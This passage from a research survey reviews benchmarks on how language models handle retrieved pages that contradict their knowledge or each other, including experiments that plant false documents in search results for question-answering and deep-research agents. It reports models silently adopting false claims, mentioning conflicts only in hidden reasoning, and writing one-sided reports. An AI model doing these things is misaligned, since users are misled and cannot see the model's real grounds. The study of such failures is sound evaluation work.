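| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 14% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 26% | 79% |

GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with one from a false page 61% of the time. Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, which is lower but measures the same behaviour. For every model, this score is half the adoption rate in the table, apparently because its denominator also includes cases where the page was right.

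Claude Opus adopted false pages about half as often as GPT-4o, and the two models accepted correct pages equally often. A model can therefore resist false pages without becoming worse at learning from correct ones. The benchmark has to test both kinds of page to show this, because a model that ignored every page would get a perfect score on the false ones.

How much the 61% matters depends on how often pages are right when they contradict a model. Suppose that in each conflict either the page or the model is right, and that the page is right in a share *p* of conflicts. At the table's rates, GPT-4o would answer correctly in 0.903*p* + 0.327(1 − *p*) of them, while a model that always copied the page would be right in *p* of them. GPT-4o would therefore do better to copy the page every time if pages are right in more than about 77% of conflicts. For Claude Opus the threshold is about 86%.

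These thresholds are rough because the rates depend on the kind of error, but they help explain why a habit of trusting pages can be useful. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without a page and 97% with the correct page. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more false pages than a typical search would return, and they caution that their rates don't describe ordinary use.

### Implausibility and confidence

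Models in ClashEval adopted a page's claim less often the further it was from their own answer. The pattern held across domains, though its strength varied by model. Claude Opus followed the page 30% less often than GPT-4o for errors of the same size.

Confidence had a similar effect. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and Wu and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the answer the model gave without a page. The higher the average, the less often the model switched to the page's answer. Each 10-point rise in probability lowered the adoption rate by about 4.5 points in the domain with the strongest effect and by about 1 point in the domain with the weakest.

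They turned this into a simple correction, which uses the answer written without the page if the model was more confident in that one. Probabilities with and without a page have different distributions, so the best version compares how each answer ranks among answers written under the same condition. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case in the table, rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it kept its own wrong answer despite a correct page about four times as often as before. The method also works only when the model's probabilities are available.

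How often a model adopts a page's answer also depends partly on the wording of the prompt. In a test with GPT-4, one prompt required strict adherence to the page and another invited the model to use "reasonable judgment" based on its own knowledge. With the second prompt, the model adopted the page's answer less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did.

### FaithEval reverses the scoring

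*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) ran a very similar experiment but counted agreement with the false page as success. This part of the benchmark used about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a school science test. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the models being tested to give the exact answer "using only the information provided in the context".

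Without a page, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With a false page, it gave the page's answer, which was scored as correct, only 47.5% of the time. People who answered a sample of the questions found the page's answer 95% of the time, so Ming and colleagues describe the model's result as a significant gap in faithfulness. *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark that describes FaithEval's method, explains such low scores by saying that models often revert to common knowledge.

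Suppose a page states that wood is magnetic, and the question asks which of several objects a magnet will attract. ClashEval would count the iron nail as the right answer, while FaithEval would count the wooden spoon. Improving a model's score on one benchmark could easily lower its score on the other.

The instructions account for some of this difference. FaithEval's prompt restricts the model to the text, so an answer from stored knowledge disobeys the user. ClashEval's standard prompt only asks the model to use the retrieved text to answer the question. FaithEval's prompt also asks for the exact answer, which discourages the model from giving the page's claim and then calling it false. The scoring rule would presumably accept such a reply, because Ming and colleagues count a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer.

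Some later users of FaithEval have dropped or reinterpreted the counterfactual questions. *Thomson*, a 2026 model report, uses the benchmark partly to test skills needed in legal work, and includes only the other two parts, on missing and contradictory information. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave the counterfactual questions to newer models and treated the true answer as correct. Models accepted FaithEval's false evidence less often than any other material in the study, which would be poor faithfulness under the original scoring.

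### Models from 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with difficult questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. They also reused the passages from Xie and colleagues.

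The models usually adopted the document's answer on everything except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek. All five can do better without a document, since they had just shown that they knew the answers.

Luo and colleagues also found that only about a third of responses told the user about the conflict. In the most common failure, *silent adoption*, the model repeated the false claim without mentioning the conflict. In *flagged adoption*, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model pointed out the conflict but still chose the false answer. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, although this correlation doesn't show that flagging was the cause.

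Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some products hide this text from users. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. When the conflict appeared only in the reasoning, a user who saw only the final answer would not learn of it. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the conflict far more often in its explanation than in its reasoning.

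A second experiment used realistic tasks. In one, a document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest, and the user asked for help turning it into personal study notes or a hospital protocol. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Across all the models, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly 100% to roughly 25% as the false claims became more plausible. The models rated plausibility, so an expert might rank the claims differently. Still, these results suggest that models warn least often about the errors that users are least likely to spot.

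In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found an equally strong effect of plausibility when they told GPT-5.2 to ignore the attached passage and rely on its own knowledge. They measured accuracy as how often the model chose the answer that matched that knowledge. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's answer, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and 33.7% when a plausible passage did. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so following them violated the instruction but wasn't always a factual error.

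The instruction also failed in the other direction. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its own answer. So telling a model which source to use doesn't fully determine which one it uses.

### Bowling balls as medicine

Medical evidence is an exception to the rule that models resist absurd claims. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment throughout both the question and the trial reports. The replacements were invented words, unrelated medicines, everyday objects such as bowling balls, and toxic or illicit substances such as mustard gas and heroin. Models had to decide whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the "treatment", or answer "uncertain".

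None of the nine models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two trained to reason before answering, refused to answer. With the trial reports attached, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, whether the replacement was a medicine or a poison. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's use of "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points on average. For the toxic substances, up to 80% of responses gave no sign that anything was wrong.

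The reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model, was only slightly more likely than the ordinary version to notice an implausible treatment, and only for some kinds of replacement. When models did notice something odd, they often explained it away. For example, one suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

The question design probably explains part of the difference from ClashEval. GPT-4o already had a different answer for the dose of olanzapine, but no model has learned a figure for how well bowling balls treat an illness. The questions also begin with "Given these studies", so an answer that reports the trial results can be true as a claim about the studies, even though the treatment is absurd. The lack of a warning is more worrying, because a patient could easily read such an answer as medical advice.

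Mo and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as it read trial reports in which "toaster" replaced the treatment's name. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell real treatments from everyday objects. After about six mentions, the classifier placed "toaster" firmly among the treatments. Random medical sentences containing the word didn't have this effect. This case study covers one word in one model, but it suggests that a consistent false text can quickly override what a model has stored about a familiar object.

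### How closely do these pages resemble the web?

Researchers who alter a page know exactly which statement is false, but the alteration can change the text in other ways. In a study by Longpre and colleagues, human raters judged 98% of the original passages to be grammatical, compared with 84% of those with ordinary name swaps and 16% of those with deliberately nonsensical swaps. A model that ignores an ungrammatical passage may be reacting to the bad grammar rather than the false claim.

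Rewriting the whole passage fixes the grammar but can change the passage's difficulty, because the new version may move the evidence or require different reasoning. A lower score could then reflect a harder text rather than stored knowledge. *MemoReason*, a 2026 benchmark, avoids this by filling the same template with real or invented facts, so the document and question keep the same structure.

A 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, as summarised by Sun and colleagues, found that models corrected their wrong answers more reliably with realistic documents than synthetic tests had suggested. But if the model's wrong answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing, the model was more likely to stick to it. This matters for pages that debunk a myth, since they have to mention it.

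The false pages in these experiments also differ from the bad pages that search-based systems encounter. Most lack clues such as a satirical setting or an old date. ClashEval's altered drug pages come closest to an honest error on a good site, with one wrong number in an otherwise correct page. The documents from Luo and colleagues look more like deliberate misinformation because they argue for the false claim and include realistic references.

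A model's stored knowledge may protect it less from false pages on the web than in laboratory tests. Most tests of resistance use questions that the model can already answer, whereas many people search because something is recent or obscure. A popular myth may also have appeared so often in the training data that the model's stored answer matches the page, and the model has no conflict to notice.

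But a search-based model usually sees more than one page. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. Its use of correct pages fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus benefited less, as it adopted the false answer 24% of the time, down from 29%, and its use of correct pages fell from 90% to 78%.

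## What do models do when pages contradict each other?

A search usually returns several pages, which may disagree with each other as well as with the model. A *source conflict* is a disagreement between fetched pages. Models often give one page's answer and leave out the other's, even when they can spot the conflict if asked. A verifier that compares the answer with its cited page will pass it whichever page the model picked.

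### Five kinds of search results

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts search results into five types by whether and why the pages differ. Each type calls for a different response.

| Type | Example | Suitable response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Pages date the Titanic's departure to "April 1912" and "10th April 1912" | Answer directly, without hedging | 161 |
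| Complementary information | Pages name different "biggest" airports, by area or by passengers | Combine the answers, but not as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Pages disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful | 62 |
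| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break* | Give the right date and disregard the wrong page | 5 |

Annotators distinguished complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could agree with all the pages at once. They often had to read more than the short extracts in the search results. For example, extracts about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

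The 458 questions came from earlier collections that tend to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is on the web. The researchers found only five cases of misinformation, and they think this is because search engines rank poor pages lower. Most of what is known about false pages therefore comes from experiments that plant them.

### Grounded answers that handle the conflict badly

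Cattan and colleagues first asked models to name the type of conflict. The five models they tested were right 53% to 65% of the time, whereas always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

The models then answered the questions with citations. A judge model, which agreed with humans on 89% of a sample of 100, decided whether each response suited the type of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of responses did. Asking the model to identify the type before answering raised this by 9 points on average, and telling it the correct type raised it by 24. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, running in its reasoning mode, show where the gains came from:

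| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model identifies the type first | Model is told the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated or false information | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model handled real disagreements worst. In a sample of its failures, it gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. When the pages agreed or one was merely old, it often hedged unnecessarily. Having the model look for conflict made its answers much less one-sided but slightly increased the unnecessary hedging.

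The share of this model's factual sentences supported by the search results barely changed, from about 96% under the ordinary prompt to about 97% when the prompt gave the correct type of conflict. One unsuitable answer about *Prison Break* gave two different release dates, each with a citation to a page that stated it. Every sentence matched its source and one of the dates was right, but the reader couldn't tell which.

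### Contradictions within Wikipedia

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tests a harder case, in which neither page is obviously right. It starts from tags that Wikipedia editors use to mark inconsistent articles. Annotators confirmed 130 of the 261 tags they checked and wrote 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages and two answers.

Some contradictions are explicit, such as whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. About 36% are implicit. In one of these, the second passage doesn't give the number of *Lusitania* survivors, so the reader has to subtract 1,195 deaths from 1,959 people aboard.

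A response counted as correct only if it gave both answers, made clear that they conflicted and favoured neither. A response that gave only one answer, or gave both but preferred one, counted as partially correct. People graded five models' responses to 48 of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models were fully correct 2% to 10% of the time, and most responses relied on a single passage.

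A prompt that drew attention to possible contradictions helped some models much more than others. Llama 3 70B rose from 10% to 44%, while GPT-4 rose from 6% to 10%. Nearly all of Llama's improvement came from explicit contradictions, where it rose from 13% to 60%, while on implicit ones it reached only 18%.

Despite its low score, GPT-4 could usually detect the contradictions. When the researchers asked it directly whether the passages contradicted each other, it found and explained the contradiction in about 88% of cases. But when they edited the passages to agree, it correctly said there was no contradiction only 44% of the time and made up reasons for a conflict in the rest. A system that reported every conflict GPT-4 claimed to find would have raised many false alarms. These models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between detecting a conflict and reporting it.

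### Several right answers and a wrong one

WikiContradict rewards a model for giving both answers, which is a bad policy when one of the pages is false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a benchmark that requires models to give all the valid answers and leave out the false ones. Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One page gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third gives a false date of 1998 for the player. A good answer includes 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998.

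RAMDocs has 500 such questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. One to three pages support each valid answer. Each question also comes with up to two pages in which the right answer was replaced with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality pages. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. A response that mentioned 1998 to warn the reader about it would presumably fail too.

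The proposed method, MADAM-RAG, uses a debate between copies of the model. Each copy answers from a single page. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The first copies then read the summary and may revise their answers. The process repeats until no answer changes, up to a maximum of three rounds. Because each page gets a separate answer, the aggregator is less likely to miss a valid answer that appears on only one page.

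The table compares the debate with a single prompt containing all the pages. It also includes the part of FaithEval with contradictory pages, where only one answer is right.

| Model | RAMDocs, single prompt | RAMDocs, debate | FaithEval, single prompt | FaithEval, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

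The debate helped considerably when there was one right answer to find, but only a little on RAMDocs. With an average of 5.5 pages per question, three full rounds also take about 20 calls to the model instead of one. GPT-4o mini scored higher on the FaithEval questions with no pages (31%) than when it read the conflicting pages in a single prompt.

In a test with two valid answers and no false pages, the single-prompt score fell by up to 8% as one answer gained more supporting pages than the other. When Wang and colleagues instead added up to three false pages, it fell by 46%. The debate's score fell less when support was uneven, but false pages lowered it too.

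### Which page wins?

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what makes a model choose one page over another. They used real web pages on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer.

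They repeated this with many pairings and in both orders to calculate each paragraph's *win rate*. If a "yes" paragraph is paired with ten "no" paragraphs and the model answers "yes" seven times, the paragraph's win rate is 70%. The data for one model, Llama 2, included 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

Paragraphs whose content closely matched the question won more often for every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers then edited paragraphs to test for cause and effect, and compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone had no effect or made the paragraph less convincing. But adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the paragraph's win rate substantially, even though the line contains no evidence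 and any website owner could add it.

Wan and colleagues interpret this as a gap between models and people, who do pay attention to such signs of credibility. But a reference is only weak evidence that a page is right, and a language model had invented the references in this test, so a model that ignored them might not have been making a mistake. The researchers also left out each page's address, date and headings, so the models had little chance to judge the source itself.

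Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source and kept everything else the same. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact concerning a fictional person, place or other entity. They first measured the probability that a model would choose table A without any source, then named a fictional source for each table and measured it again. The difference is the source preference:

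$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

If a model chooses table A over table B with probability 50% at first, and 70% once A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, it has a 20-point preference for the agency. Averaged over 7,440 pairs of tables, models preferred government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Since the facts were fictional and equally plausible, these preferences were neither right nor wrong. On the real web, they would help when official pages are more accurate and do harm when a popular source is wrong.

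Models also favor some real publishers over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that these preferences depend on the subject. For health research, models tended to choose a leading medical journal over a computational linguistics venue. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied agents choosing items such as products and papers, rather than settling factual disputes. Of 144 combinations of model and source, 110 showed a clear preference for or against the source. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

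Repetition can override these preferences. Schuster and colleagues found that models could switch to a less credible source if its information appeared more than once, although further training reduced this effect by up to 79%. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B one page on each side of a question and then added more. Redundant pages still swayed the answer, though paraphrases of the same page lost their influence faster than distinct pages. Counting pages makes sense if they are independent, but it is a poor guide on the web, where many sites copy the same story.

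Dates have a less consistent effect. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) attached artificial dates to passages and had seven models rank them by relevance. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. The dates reversed more than a quarter of Llama 3 8B's choices between two passages. But the models in *HoH* often repeated outdated passages even when dates were visible. A date may therefore influence which pages reach the model without ensuring that it uses the newest one.

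Page order changed error rates considerably in *HoH*, but swapping the two passages in WikiContradict made little difference.

Most of these experiments force models to choose between the conflicting claims. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked one of the two facts, even though nothing in the tables showed which was right.

### Losing a disagreement during the search

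A research agent has more chances than a simple question-answering system to find a conflict between sources, but also more chances to omit it. The reader sees a disagreement only if the agent finds it in the search, records it in its notes and keeps it in the final draft. Yu and colleagues call reconciling sources one of the main challenges for these agents, and treat consistency across sources as a separate goal from grounding.

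A search can hide the contradiction between pages before the agent has read any of them. Some fact-checking systems write a hypothetical article about a claim and search for pages that resemble it. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) slanted these articles for or against 500 claims, and the searches returned substantially different evidence. The final verdicts stayed similar, so a slanted search doesn't always produce a slanted answer. Wan and colleagues found that Google returned many of the same pages for opposite phrasings of a question, which would limit how much a slanted query could hide.

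An agent can also stop searching too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 invented tasks. In one, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No page states the right answer, Brindle Components, but the agent can work it out by combining certificates and delivery records. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers then add one page, a short trade review that names a different supplier.

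| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

These are recent models that had shown they could solve most of the tasks. GPT-5.4 retrieved the false page and at least one accurate record in all 100 tasks, so the problem wasn't that search returned only bad information. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16% of tasks, down from 45%.

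A simple model in the paper shows how stopping early can produce these errors. Suppose an agent has seen the false page, needs *m* more searches to disprove it, and has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. Even if it always accepts the disproof once it has it, it will give the false answer with probability

$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping at each of its five remaining searches has a 67% chance of stopping before it finishes them, and a larger search budget doesn't help once it has stopped.

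Other results support this explanation. GPT-5.4 got 91 of 100 tasks right when the researchers put all the records and the false page directly into its prompt, but only 12 when it had to search in the same series of tests. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the search score to 28. More specific instructions to check summaries against records raised it to 64 or 67, but they came close to describing the trap. The explanation doesn't cover every failure, though. In two of the three search histories the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even after it had retrieved evidence against that answer.

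The page's apparent source had some effect. On tasks it had previously solved, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer 84% of the time when the page was a trade review, 83% when it was an official audit report and 54% when it was a hedged, anonymous forum post.

*DRNOISE* is deliberately harsh because the false page is the only one that answers the question directly. Replacing one set of records with a page that stated the true answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 63. Many real questions have a page that states the true answer, but people doing financial or legal research may well have to choose between a convenient summary and scattered records that contradict it.

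### From notes to draft

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether false pages in search results lead agents to endorse false conclusions in long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and added them to the search results of two open agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it just quoted or refuted it. A single false document raised the average adoption rate from 0% to 54.7%.

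DeerFlow keeps the retrieved documents in its notes and passes them to the component that writes the report, while WebThinker compresses each document into a shorter record, then drafts and edits one section at a time. With three false documents presented as papers from prestigious institutions, DeerFlow adopted their conclusion in 67% of reports and WebThinker in 55%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that WebThinker's extra steps may filter out some false claims. The compression could presumably also remove an accurate page that disagrees with the others.

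Timing made the largest difference. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the false documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived partway through and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final draft. After receiving early documents, the agent can still find sources that outweigh them, but it can put a late one into the report with little further checking. The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered.

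Extra false documents added little in these tests, although repetition had a strong effect in shorter ones. Adoption peaked at 61% with three false documents and was 58.3% with five. Presentation mattered more, with 61% adoption for documents written like research papers and 37.5% for social media posts.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five search-enabled models all identified as misleading when asked to check them. Three of these models also ran the agents. Like GPT-4 on WikiContradict, the models could recognise a problem when their only task was to check for it, but often didn't act on it while writing something else. Asking DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified lowered adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

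The team also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, by supplying the documents as local files and leaving its web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. It was much better at dismissing obscure institutions, adopting the conclusion only 8% of the time when the sources had low authority.

These rates cover more than source conflict. Some of the false conclusions were about studies or events that don't exist, and there may have been no web page contradicting them.

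### One-sided reports

Reports can also leave out disagreement when nobody has planted a false page. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions and 135 expert questions to nine public search and research products. They split each answer into statements and used a language model to label them. An answer to a debate question counted as *one-sided* unless it included at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. A one-sided answer also counted as *overconfident* if it had the most confident tone on a five-point scale.

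The table gives the results for research agents in August 2025. The last column is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported.

| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
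| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

Perplexity's ordinary search was one-sided on more than 83% of debate questions and very confident on over 90%. The research agents usually avoided the most confident tone, but a cautiously worded answer can still leave out the other side's arguments.

Part of the result comes from how the questions were worded. Many, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", assume an answer, and a user who asks this may want only the reasons. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5 could write one-sided reports in opposite directions when they reversed the question, which suggests that it was following the user's framing. The test also doesn't establish whether the fetched pages disagreed, so we can't tell whether the one-sidedness came from the search or the draft.

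The support figures are less certain than they look in the table, because the judge model's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). Still, poor grounding doesn't easily explain GPT-5's result. More than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided, even though the listed sources supported seven in eight of its relevant statements. Its reports also averaged 142 statements, any one of which could have presented the other side.

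## Should a system repeat its sources or correct them?

A model that finds an error in a page can repeat it, replace it with the right answer or report both. Benchmarks differ on which response counts as correct. ClashEval counted adopting a false page's claim as a failure, while FaithEval counted it as a success. There are three main positions on the underlying question of what a system owes its user. *Strict faithfulness* is the view that a system should report the supplied text and leave judgment to the reader. *Truthfulness*, taken as a rule of conduct, is the view that a system is responsible for whatever it asserts, wherever it found the claim. The *conditional position* is that the right behaviour depends on the task.

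### Reporting the text as it stands

Strict faithfulness has several advantages. The user chose the document and may know things about it that the model doesn't. The document may also be newer than the model's training data. If the model adds nothing of its own, the reader can trace every statement to a passage and knows where to look when something seems wrong. A model that departs from the text can also introduce its own errors, as GPT-4o did when it rejected a false dose of olanzapine but replaced it with another wrong dose from its stored knowledge.

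*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that requires models to answer only from a given document, even when outside knowledge conflicts with it. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document from the web, a user's request and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover areas such as finance, medicine and law. Judge models pass a response only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. A model that corrects a mistake in the document from outside knowledge should therefore fail.

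Jacovi and colleagues don't argue that models should always behave this way. They distinguish factuality with respect to a given text from factuality with respect to the world, and aim to measure only the first. The strict rule also helps with a practical problem, which is that models may have seen the documents in training. The researchers argue that the test still measures whether a model can keep to the text it is given, which early training doesn't optimise. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the same prompts and updated the judges.

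This benchmark's judges also disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise avoid ungrounded claims by saying almost nothing. For example, if the user asked why a company's revenue fell, the model might say only that the company "faced challenges".

Strict faithfulness works well when a tenant asks for a summary of a lease. Suppose the lease gives the flat's floor area as 80 square metres and the land register gives 65. The summary should give 80, because that is the figure in the contract. If the model silently changed it to 65, the tenant would be misinformed about the agreement and might not notice a discrepancy worth disputing. But the tenant would also want to know about the register, and the FACTS rule forbids the model to mention it. The model could at most suggest measuring the flat, which adds no outside fact.

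In practice, judges would miss some corrections. Jacovi and colleagues compared their three original judges with human verdicts on 402 responses. With the best prompt for each, the judges passed 32%, 45% and 56% of the responses that humans had marked as ungrounded. These rates are rough because there were only about 60 such responses.

### Answering for what you assert

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements. It distinguishes this from honesty, which means saying what the system believes. A system that believed a wrong source could therefore repeat the error and still be honest.

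No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard is broader than a ban on lying and easier to apply, because nobody has to establish what the system intended.

ClashEval includes an altered page on olanzapine that gives a maximum daily dose of 45 mg, where the original gives 30 mg. If a patient supplies this page and asks for the maximum dose, a system that could have looked up the drug elsewhere but simply answers "45 mg" has negligently stated a falsehood. Strict faithfulness gives the wrong result here, and citing the page is a poor excuse because the patient will act on the dose.

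The standard is more lenient about an error that no reasonable check would have caught, such as an honest mistake on the only page about an obscure subject. Someone still has to decide how much checking is reasonable, since a specialist can spend hours on a single claim. The answer presumably depends on what happens if the claim is wrong, so ten minutes of extra searching is worthwhile for a drug dose but excessive for a quiz answer.

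### When the task decides

The conditional position seems the obvious compromise. On this view, the system should keep to the text when answering the tenant, who asked about a document, but check the text when answering the patient, who asked about the world. FACTS Grounding fits this view fairly well, since each of its prompts includes an instruction to use only the document.

Choosing whether to repeat or correct a source is harder when one request gives reasons for both. Luo and colleagues' tests included a document with the wrong procedure for stab wounds. Turning that document into a hospital protocol is an editing task, which favours keeping to the text, but people will treat the result as medical advice, which favours correcting it. A system that decided by task type alone would leave the error in the protocol.

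A system should repeat a source's error when the reader wants to know what the document says, and correct it when the reader will rely on the output for facts about the world. Users often don't say which they want, and a summary may serve both purposes once someone forwards it.

### Attributing the claim

Often the system doesn't have to choose, because an attributed claim can be faithful to a wrong page and still true. Here are four possible answers to the patient's question:

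| Answer | Faithful to its sources? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "The maximum is 45 mg", citing the altered page | Yes | No |
| "The maximum is 30 mg", citing the altered page | No | Yes |
| "According to this page, the maximum is 45 mg" | Yes | Yes, but the patient may take it as advice |
| "This page gives 45 mg, but UpToDate gives 30 mg", citing both | Yes | Yes |

The last answer is both faithful and truthful. A verifier can match each figure to its own source, and the patient learns there is a problem. Similarly, the lease summary can give 80 square metres and add that the register gives 65. Both answers would fail under the FACTS rule because the second source is not in the prompt.

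Attribution alone isn't enough. The third answer contains no false statement, but a patient could reasonably read it as a recommendation. A system that put "according to" before every sentence would almost never state a falsehood, but readers would have to judge all the sources themselves. Attribution therefore helps most when the answer also includes a reason for doubt. When the evidence clearly favours one figure, the answer should identify that figure as the better supported one.

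### How Wikipedia handles it

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with the same problem for years. Under the site's verifiability policy, as of April 2024, editors can't add information until a reliable source has published it, even if they are sure it is true. The source must directly support the information as the article presents it.

A source's reliability depends on the work, its author, the publication, the publisher and the claim it is cited for. A newspaper that is fine for politics may be unsuitable for medicine. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources. Editors can sometimes cite an unreliable source for information about itself, which is close to allowing a claim when it is attributed to the source but not when it is stated as fact.

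When reliable sources disagree, Wikipedia editors follow a rule called *due weight*. They describe the majority view and any significant minority views in rough proportion to their prominence, and can leave out views that hardly anyone holds. They also say in the text who holds each view. Editors generally don't count content farms as reliable, so a hundred copies of a story on them should add no weight. Language models, by contrast, often give extra weight to repeated claims.

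The policy's best-known phrase, which once set the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth", caused years of argument. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* quotes the full sentence, which defines the threshold as whether readers can check that a reliable source has published the material, not whether editors think unsourced material is true. So the phrase was aimed at editors who wanted to add things without a source.

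Many people took Wikipedia's phrase "verifiability, not truth" to mean that Wikipedia didn't care about truth. Editors voted on new wording in October 2011, in Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011). One supporter of a change understood the phrase but had seen others misread it or use it in legalistic arguments against the policy's intent. Another called it the "single most idiotic thing about Wikipedia". By 2024 the phrase survived only in a footnote. Wikipedia's explanatory essay *Verifiable but not false* rejects the misreading and discusses how to keep known falsehoods out. A second essay, *Verifiability, and truth*, argues that content must match the known facts as well as its sources. Neither essay is official policy.

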